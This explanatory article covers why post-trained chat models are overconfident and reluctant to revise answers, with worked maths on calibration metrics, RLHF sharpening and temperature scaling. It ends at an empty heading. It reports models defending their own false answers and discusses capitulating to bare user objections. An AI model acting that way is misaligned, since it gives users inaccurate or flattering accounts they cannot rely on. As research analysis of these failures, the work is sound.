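# Why instruction-tuned and RLHF-trained chat models are overconfident and reluctant to revise their answers

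## What it means for a chat model to be calibrated and to revise an answer

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people in conversation. Such models tend to express more certainty than their accuracy warrants, and they often do not correct their mistakes.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2023, showed both faults in a short exchange. A user asked whether 10733 is a prime number. GPT-4 answered no, claiming that it factors into 3 × 3577. But 10733 is prime, and 3 × 3577 is 10731. When asked in a separate conversation only whether 10733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

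The exchange comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which used 1,500 yes-or-no questions written to elicit the pattern. The researchers chose problems that a model cannot solve in a single step, so the scores are weak evidence of accuracy in ordinary use. GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right. It opened with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, and whenever it was wrong, it then justified the answer. When the researchers showed it the false claims from those justifications in isolation, it rejected 87% of them. ChatGPT, which got about 40% of the questions right, rejected 67% of its own false claims.

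Newer models still build on their errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked long factual replies from the open Qwen3 models claim by claim. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the eight-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model fabricated far less overall, but its errors were more clustered. Some of the clustering may occur only because some parts of a reply are harder than others. Chakrabarti limited the comparison to replies that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which reduces that concern but doesn't remove it.

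### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdot p(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \cdots$$

Here $y_1$ is the first token of the reply, $y_2$ the second, and so on, so each token's probability depends on the prompt and all earlier tokens of the reply. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to give more probability to the tokens that came next in a vast body of existing text. To produce new text, software draws one token from the model's distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, without going back to delete earlier tokens. Once GPT-4 had produced "No" about 10733, that word was part of the input for everything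 after it, and in ordinary writing an explanation agrees with the answer it explains.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant.

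Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. They usually mask the prompt so that only the reply's tokens count toward the loss, which means the model practices writing only the assistant's side of a conversation. According to Lambert, the standard recipe at the time of ChatGPT's release used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly written by other models.

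All of this training uses a chat template, which turns a conversation into a single string. Hidden markers show where each turn begins and ends, and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or the "system" (standing instructions, usually from the developer). The string ends with a marker that opens an assistant turn, which cues the model to reply. In one of Lambert's samples, the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the assistant answers "Oh just 6", and the user asks "Are you sure about that?" The model receives all of this as one text to continue, and only the markers identify "Oh just 6" as its own answer.

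Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from comparisons. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score $r(x, y)$. The standard version turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the chosen reply $y_c$ to the rejected reply $y_r$:

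$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the collected pairs. If one reply scores one point higher than the other, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time. A reply's truth affects its score only to the extent that it influenced the raters' choices.

Policy optimisation then shifts the chat model (the "policy", $\pi$) towards replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

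$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the two distributions over replies have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) pursues this goal by trial. It samples replies from the current model, scores them, estimates how much better or worse each one did than expected, and raises or lowers the probability of its tokens accordingly, with a clipping rule that limits the size of each step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no sampling. It works on the preference pairs directly. Let $s(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much likelier a reply is under the current model than under the reference model. The loss on a pair is then

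$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big)$$

which falls as the model makes the chosen reply relatively more likely, and the rejected reply relatively less likely, than the reference model does.

RL with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a direct check of the answer, which is often possible in mathematics and code. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, a program extracts the final number and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. In this simple form, the reward is the same whether the model gives its answer hesitantly or confidently.

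Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document a whole sequence of this kind in *Olmo 3*, with data and intermediate models open to inspection. They pretrained the larger base model on about 5.5 trillion tokens, gave it two shorter rounds of further text prediction, and then applied SFT, followed by DPO and finally RL with verifiable rewards. They deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the base model's later training data to prepare it for post-training. This matters when comparing base and chat models, because a recent base model has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, even though nobody has yet trained it to be an assistant. Lambert also describes recipes of 2026 in which developers train ten or so specialist models and then distil them into one. It is hard to tell which stage produced a given habit in a released model of that sort, and the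 cleanest evidence comes from models whose developers publish the intermediate checkpoints.

### Calibration and the ways of reading confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ should be right:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Researchers have repeatedly found chat models worse calibrated than their base models. The meaning of such a finding depends on how they measured confidence, which can be done in several ways.

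Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the letter "A", "B", "C" or "D". For a longer answer, it is the product of the token probabilities, usually corrected for length. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean, which corrects for length, of 0.71. A researcher could report either. The measure applies to a particular wording, so if a model splits its probability between "Holland" and "the Netherlands", each gets low confidence even when the model gives no weight to any other country.

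A model's uncertainty about its next token can also be reassuringly low in the middle of a false passage, because a fluent continuation of an invented claim is easy to predict. Chakrabarti tracked this uncertainty around the first unsupported claim in a reply. It jumped at the claim and fell by half within a single token, whereas the disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve.

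P(True) is the probability a model gives to the token "True" when it is shown a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The implementation in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of common variants of the word, such as its capitalised form, because a tokenizer treats them as separate tokens. Since the model judges a whole answer, P(True) depends less on wording than the probability of the answer's own tokens does.

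Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states, either as a number or as a phrase such as "fairly sure". Researchers must convert phrases to numbers to score them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) gave models seven options from "very low" to "very high", spaced evenly from 0 to 1. On that scale "very high" means certainty, so a model that gives this rating to answers that are right 95% of the time is scored as slightly overconfident. Users also infer confidence from behaviour, such as hedging or refusing to answer.

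These readings can disagree within the same model. *ConfTuner* (2025), which proposes a training method for stated confidence, attributes this to ordinary training, which does not teach models to state confidence. A model generates "Confidence: 80%" as a sequence of tokens, by the same process as the rest of the reply, and the usual training objectives do not tie the number to the probability of the answer that precedes it.

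A weakness of token probabilities is that they depend on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability in different contexts, using five open models and four question sets. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The bare-question scores were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, while the scores after the original prompt were overconfident in all 20. In 8 of the 20, changing the context reversed whether the token score or the stated confidence was better calibrated. Some of the increase is expected, because the models had chosen their most likely tokens under that same prompt. But the ranking of the answers by score also changed, which a uniform increase would not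 explain.

Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the request. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two current models 99 trivia questions and had them rate the same fixed answers under differently worded requests. The ratings shifted by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and the change in wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. One model, DeepSeek Flash, was right 91% of the time and stated a similar level of confidence when it gave its answers. When a second request asked how likely the same answers were to be correct, its average confidence fell to 78%. The study is small, with eight or nine wrong answers per model. It also uses the name P(True) for this second rating, which the model writes out as text, so readers cannot tell from the label alone what a study measured.

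### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between each confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

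$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, of which seven are right, and ten at 60%, of which six are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so those ten answers add 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36, so those ten add 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40. Dividing the total of 4.90 by twenty answers gives a Brier score of 0.245.

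Changing the reported confidences shows that the two measures reward different things. The last column gives AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| Confidence on the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
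| 65% on everything | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |

A model can bring its ECE to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence, but this doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score penalises that slightly here, and would penalise it more if the groups differed more in accuracy. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so lowering 90% to 70% leaves it unchanged if the order stays the same.

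ECE has no sign, so a value of 0.10 may come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mix of the two. Finding out which predominates requires comparing average confidence with accuracy (75% against 65% in the example). ECE also depends on the choice of bins and on what counts as a prediction. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, for instance, scored the confidence their models gave to all four options of each question. Three of the four are wrong, so a model that gives high confidence to every option scores very badly, and the resulting ECE cannot be compared with one calculated from chosen answers alone.

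Mistakes in the answer key can make a model look overconfident by marking its right answers as wrong. When Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%.

### Error, overconfidence and abstention

A model can be wrong without being overconfident. The four wrong answers at 60% confidence in the example are what a calibrated model should produce. A model that is right 95% of the time but always claims certainty is overconfident by five percentage points, even though it makes few errors.

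Abstention, or declining to answer, is a decision about how to act on one's confidence. If the model in the example declines whenever its confidence is below 70%, it drops the ten answers at 60%, and its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 65% to 70%. Yet the ECE doubles to 0.20, because the remaining answers are the overconfident ones. Abstaining more can therefore make a model look worse calibrated, and a calibrated model may never abstain.

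An example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows how errors, failures to abstain and overconfidence differ. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for a person's birthday and told to answer only if it knew it. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. These answers are errors, and also failures to abstain, since the model had the option not to answer. Whether they are overconfident depends on whether confidence is judged by the model's probabilities or by the wording of its replies. The three different dates suggest that the model's probability was spread thinly over many dates, which is about right for a fact it doesn't know. But each reply gave the user a definite date and no sign of that spread.

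### Four kinds of revision

A model may revise an answer unprompted, when asked to check it, after an objection, or after receiving new information. Revising well in one of these situations is weak evidence that the model will do so in the others, because it has different information to work with in each.

In unprompted correction, a model writes something false and then withdraws it within the same reply. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do this in a limited number of cases. In the 2024 LessWrong essay *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist says that chat models are extremely reluctant to do it and hardly ever write anything like "I notice that I am confused".

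Checking on request means that a model assesses a claim when someone asks whether it is right. GPT-4's rejection of 87% of false claims is an example, and it shows that a model can fail to correct an error in its reply but still identify it when asked. However, the check differed from the original question in two ways. It was narrower, and it was asked in a new conversation that didn't include the wrong answer. For the prime numbers, the correct answer for every proposed factor was also "No", so a bias towards "No" would have helped. Asking for a check later in the same conversation is a harder test, because the earlier answer is still in view and the template marks it as the assistant's.

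A bare objection, such as "Are you sure about that?" or "I think that's wrong", gives no reason, but it may still carry a little information if people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a model's answer is 80% likely to be right, and users object to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. After an objection, the answer is still 57% likely to be right (0.16 out of 0.28). Under these assumptions, the model should keep its answer but lower its confidence. Repeating the answer with full confidence would be a mistake, and so would apologising and switching. A test that counts only how many wrong answers a model corrects would favour a model that always switches, so a fair test must also include objections to right answers.

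New evidence, such as a calculation, a document, a program's output, or a counterargument, gives the model something to assess. The right response depends on the quality of that evidence, which may be false. *PHRBench* (2026) tests that case by placing a false premise in the prompt, across 4,820 questions and prompt variants and 18 models. Compared with truthful added context, the false premises lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and by 16.9 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Separately from accuracy, the benchmark classifies whether the model accepted the premise, worked around it without comment, or identified and corrected it. A model could accept the falsehood and still reach the right answer, or correct it and then go wrong for another reason. It was relatively rare for a model to both correct the premise and answer correctly.

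## How calibration changes between the base model and the chat model

Much of the early evidence that base models are well calibrated comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave multiple-choice questions to base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt labelled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the researchers used the probability the model assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a broad collection of tasks, and on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Calibration generally improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples.

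The result depended on the format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Putting twenty examples in the prompt did not help. When the models judged their own answers without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually lay near 50%. So before any post-training, these base models could weigh listed options against each other but were much worse at rejecting all of them.

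In a short experiment in the same paper, a model that Anthropic had trained from these base models with RLHF gave letter probabilities that appeared very miscalibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then showed the same change in GPT-4, with two calibration plots for one subset of MMLU. The model's confidence generally matched its accuracy before post-training, but the match was significantly worse afterwards. Yet on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model scored 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%, so GPT-4 had not become worse at choosing answers.

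OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the training, so nobody outside the company can tell which stage changed the probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of what is known about the change therefore comes from open models.

### Six open models before and after post-training

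Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of six open models on MMLU. The base model received each question as plain text. The chat model received it once as the same plain text and once in its chat template, with the answer in an assistant turn. Earlier comparisons had changed the training and the prompt format together, and testing the chat model on plain text separates their effects.

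The table gives the ECE in each condition, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Base model, plain text | Chat model, plain text | Chat model, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 (62.8%) | 0.118 (68.8%) | 0.167 (69.1%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 (74.0%) | 0.080 (78.6%) | 0.109 (79.3%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 (67.7%) | 0.240 (69.8%) | 0.242 (73.0%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 (81.4%) | 0.113 (82.1%) | 0.137 (83.2%) |
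| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 (49.5%) | 0.384 (57.0%) | 0.421 (58.1%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 (73.0%) | 0.223 (74.4%) | 0.245 (74.5%) |

On average, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points and then by 1.1, but the Brier score got worse at both steps.

The average depends heavily on Gemma 3 4B. Without it, the rise from post-training is 9.3 points. In Llama 3.1 70B, the template caused a slightly larger rise (2.9 points) than post-training did (2.2), while in Qwen3 4B the template made almost no difference. Post-training was the larger cause in most of these models, but its effect varied more than tenfold between them.

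The change can be extreme. With the template, Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 41.9% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.421, which is about what a model would get by putting nearly all its probability on one option every time. Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on 20.7% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.109, so its probabilities still reflected a good deal of uncertainty. This interpretation assumes that the ECE figures cover only the chosen answers. The paper says that it scored all four options, but a fully confident model with Gemma's accuracy would then have an ECE of only about 0.21.

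The researchers repeated the comparison with P(True) and with stated confidence, this time asking about every option in turn. Averaged over the six models, the ECE of P(True) was 0.10 for the base models, 0.27 for the chat models on plain text, and 0.29 with the template. For confidence stated as a percentage, the three values were 0.39, 0.55 and 0.61. Base models therefore did better on every measure, but their stated percentages were poor as well. The claim that base models are calibrated is mainly a claim about their probabilities. The effect of the template was also less regular here, since it improved P(True) in three of the six models. (A separate test by the same researchers, on whether a model trusts an answer more when the template marks it as its own, concerns what the template does and not what training does.)

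### Which stage does the damage

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call their chat models "instruction-tuned", but the models had been through all of post-training, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm to calibration came from instruction tuning and how much from reinforcement learning. Researchers who have tried to separate the two effects disagree.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that instruction tuning generally made LLaMA-7B's calibration worse, increasingly so as training continued. They measured the ECE of its token probabilities on three tasks: predicting a random token in ordinary text, producing the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and choosing a letter on MMLU. Alpaca, a dataset that OpenAI's GPT-3 generated from 175 seed tasks, worsened calibration more than an equal-sized sample from OpenAssistant,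 which volunteers wrote. The researchers suspected that this was because Alpaca's examples were too alike. A plot showed that its replies clustered more tightly, but they did not test the effect of diversity separately.

LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, harmed calibration less than training all the parameters. After one pass over the OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA itself, perhaps because it had learned to follow the question format, but its calibration worsened over the next two passes.

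Zhu and colleagues next applied RLHF, using PPO, to their Alpaca-tuned model. ECE did not rise significantly over three passes, but this is fairly weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. They used LoRA for the PPO stage, and LoRA had already limited the damage during instruction tuning. They also started from the worst-calibrated of their tuned models, which left less room for further harm.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested the base Mistral-7B model, a version with instruction tuning only, and a version with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

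Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those that gave the same answer in any wording, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 tests on models from four families, using trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Many of the chat models were overconfident.

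Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation of why base models are calibrated in this sense, although nobody trains them to be. If a model has 70% confidence in its answers to a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right, moving some probability away from its leading answer on all those questions would reduce its next-token loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based on its confidence alone, would reduce the loss. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds such adjustments whenever they are easy to learn.

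For the adjustment to be easy, the model must be able to predict, before it writes the first token, how its own answers will be distributed. This was tested by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to make that prediction on grade-school mathematics problems. Where the add-on succeeded, the model was well calibrated. The argument also covers instruction tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining, but not RLHF, DPO or RL with verifiable rewards. It gives no reason to expect calibration after these methods, though it doesn't predict that they must cause miscalibration.

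This argument applies only to questions that resemble the training data, so it does not rule out the damage that Zhu and colleagues found from instruction tuning, even though that stage uses the "right" loss. Three passes over a small, uniform dataset can teach a model a level of confidence that suits those examples but not MMLU. The two results are compatible if instruction tuning is harmful when the data are narrow and the training is long, and fairly harmless otherwise.

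Evidence from the open Tülu 3 recipe suggests that the harm can accumulate across training stages. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed the eight-billion-parameter model from base to SFT to DPO to RL with verifiable rewards, and found that its first-token probabilities became more concentrated at each stage. After the last stage, 3.83% of its answers met the paper's definition of a confident error. This was 13.7 times the base model's rate (implying about 0.3%) and 37% above the rate after DPO (implying about 2.8%). However, the count leaves out correct answers, and a model that became more confident about everything would produce more confident errors even if the extra confidence were mostly justified.

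Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The probability a model assigns to an answer letter and the share of its sampled replies that give that answer do not necessarily change together. RLHF may separately raise stated confidence if reward models give higher scores to confident wording. Question wording also affects the results. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The base model was already well calibrated on individual paraphrases, but the chat model's answers changed more with the wording, which a test with a single phrasing would miss.

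For models that reason before answering, the ranking of training methods by calibration also depends on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own attempts. The model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason. SFT preserved useful confidence during reasoning. After reasoning, the distilled model's confidence tended to be lower on correct attempts, so discarding its low-confidence attempts made the results worse.

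Measurement cannot explain all of the difference, though. Kadavath and colleagues used letter probabilities, as Zhu and colleagues did on MMLU, yet their RLHF model looked very miscalibrated. *The Alignment Paradox* also used token probabilities and found further concentration after SFT. The remaining difference more likely comes from training, because Zhu and colleagues ran a light form of PPO on one small model. Both stages can damage calibration, and how much each contributes depends on the data, the length of training and how much the method lets the model change.

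### Why reinforcement learning sharpens probabilities

The RLHF objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution. For a single prompt, with the KL term written out, the task is to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard steps. Add the constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y)$, and set the result to zero:

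$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging gives $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta + c$, where $c$ is the same for every reply. Taking exponentials then gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that there is no other maximum. It rewrites the objective as $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The second term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and lowers the total everywhere else.

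The same form appears in physics as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as an application of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ as the evidence. Under this interpretation, the reward serves as evidence about which reply is best, even when it is unrelated to truth.

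For two competing answers, $Z$ cancels and only the odds matter:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the starting model is split 60/40 between answers $a$ and $b$, $a$ gets one more point of reward, and $\beta = 0.5$. The reward multiplies the starting odds of 1.5 by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, which gives odds of about 11.1, or a split of 92/8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same reward gap would put more than 99.99% on $a$. If $b$ got the extra point instead, with $\beta = 0.5$, the split would be 17/83.

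Sharpening from 60% to 92% would be justified if the reward reliably picked out the right answer to each question. It is a problem when the model cannot tell in advance which questions it will get right. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that RLHF and RL with verifiable rewards follow the same formula and differ only in the source of the reward. So suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a large group of questions all look alike to the model. On each question, the model is split 60/40 between two answers, and its leading answer is right 60% of the time.

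This model starts out perfectly calibrated. Across the group, the leading answer earns an average reward of 0.6 and the other earns 0.4, a gap of 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are again multiplied by $e^2$, and the model ends up assigning 92% probability to an answer that is still right 60% of the time, so it is no longer calibrated. The training has still done what it was designed to do, because choosing the leading answer more often earns more reward.

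If the model puts probability $q$ on the leading answer, its average next-token loss on this group is $-0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.6$. The loss is 0.67 there and 1.05 at 92%. It is higher at 92% because the model gives the right answer very little probability in 40% of cases. A loss that is lowest when the stated probability equals the true frequency is called a proper loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues base their argument on this property. The reward is not proper in this sense, because it doesn't penalize a wrong answer more when the model was nearly certain of it.

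The formula describes the model that would result if training fully maximized the objective. Real training stops earlier, and a single set of parameters must work for every prompt, so the calculation explains the direction of the change better than its size.

### Preference collapse

By the reward model's formula, a one-point lead corresponds to a preference of about 73% among raters, yet the trained model in the first example gives the higher-scoring reply 92%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this overshoot preference collapse. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, it means that

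$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

An earlier paper from the same research group, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), treats collapse as the extreme case of a bias that the KL penalty introduces. By the formula above, the trained model would match the raters' 73% if the starting model were split evenly and $\beta$ were exactly 1. A smaller $\beta$ raises that figure, to 88% at $\beta = 0.5$, and any preference in the starting model shifts the result toward the reply it already favors. The trained model can therefore give the same reply almost every time even when raters disagree.

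Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency extends to questions outside the preference data. A model that has learned to concentrate probability on one of two replies also concentrates it on one of four answer letters in a multiple-choice question, whether or not that letter is right. This would explain why training on conversations affects confidence on MMLU.

The evidence for that last step is indirect. The researchers show that models trained on preferences are overconfident on multiple-choice questions, but any other cause of sharpening would produce the same result. A more direct test would be to train two models on the same preference data, one with an objective that matches the raters' proportions and one with the usual objective, and compare their calibration on questions outside the data. Xiao and colleagues also chose their four models because they were poorly calibrated. They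 excluded the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests, so preference training doesn't always lead to severe overconfidence.

### What temperature scaling can restore

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

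A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution but keeps the options in the same order, so the model's chosen answer and its accuracy do not change. Researchers usually fit $T$ on questions with known answers. *BaseCal* (2026) instead fits $T$ by matching the chat model's probabilities to those of its base model, which requires no answer key.

Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected their RLHF model's calibration on three evaluations. This suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated differences already present in the base model's probabilities and had not destroyed the information in them. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature could not undo.

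In the formula for the optimum, a reward adds $(r(a) - r(b))/\beta$ to the log-odds, whereas temperature scaling divides them by $T$. In the example that went from 60/40 to 92/8, a temperature of about 5.9 restores the original split. Suppose the model was split 80/20 on another question and training added the same amount to its log-odds. Its odds rise from 4 to about 29.6, and the same temperature brings them back to a split of 64/36, well short of 80/20. One temperature can undo the training on every question only if the amount added was proportional to the model's original log-odds, meaning that the reward favoured answers in proportion to how strongly the model already did. When the reward has reversed the order of the answers, as in the move from 60/40 to 17/83, no temperature can restore it.

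Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with calibration-aware fine-tuning, a short round of further training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. The first figure in each cell is the ECE on new questions from the same three datasets, and the second is the ECE on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark they did not use for fitting.

| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
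|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error on familiar datasets. On ARC-Challenge, it removed between 12% (Olmo 2) and 74% (Vicuna). Evidently, only some models are overconfident in the uniform way that a single number can correct. The extra training did better than temperature scaling in six of the eight comparisons, and it also slightly raised accuracy on the familiar datasets. This result does not show that preference collapse caused the miscalibration, because training on correct answers with a proper loss should improve calibration whatever had damaged it.

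Xiao and colleagues also tried a version that trained the model on the text of the questions as well as the answers. On the familiar datasets, Tülu 3's accuracy rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 for the simpler version. Training only to reduce ECE drove the model towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

Temperature scaling also does not change the model's wording, so someone reading the reply sees the same definite sentence as before. It corrects a probability that software reads from the model, which helps a program decide when to pass a question to a person. Generating the reply at a temperature of 2.5 would not help, because it would make unlikely tokens more probable at every step, including ones that turn a correct sentence into nonsense.

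## What imitation of expert answers teaches a model about its own errors

One possible explanation for the definite wording of a chat model's replies is that the model has learned to write like an expert. This argument comes from the 2024 LessWrong essay that described chat models as hardly ever noticing their own confusion. It combines the claim that a language model treats what it has just written as information about the world with the claim that instruction tuning makes it write like someone who has good information.

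### Reading an expert and writing as one

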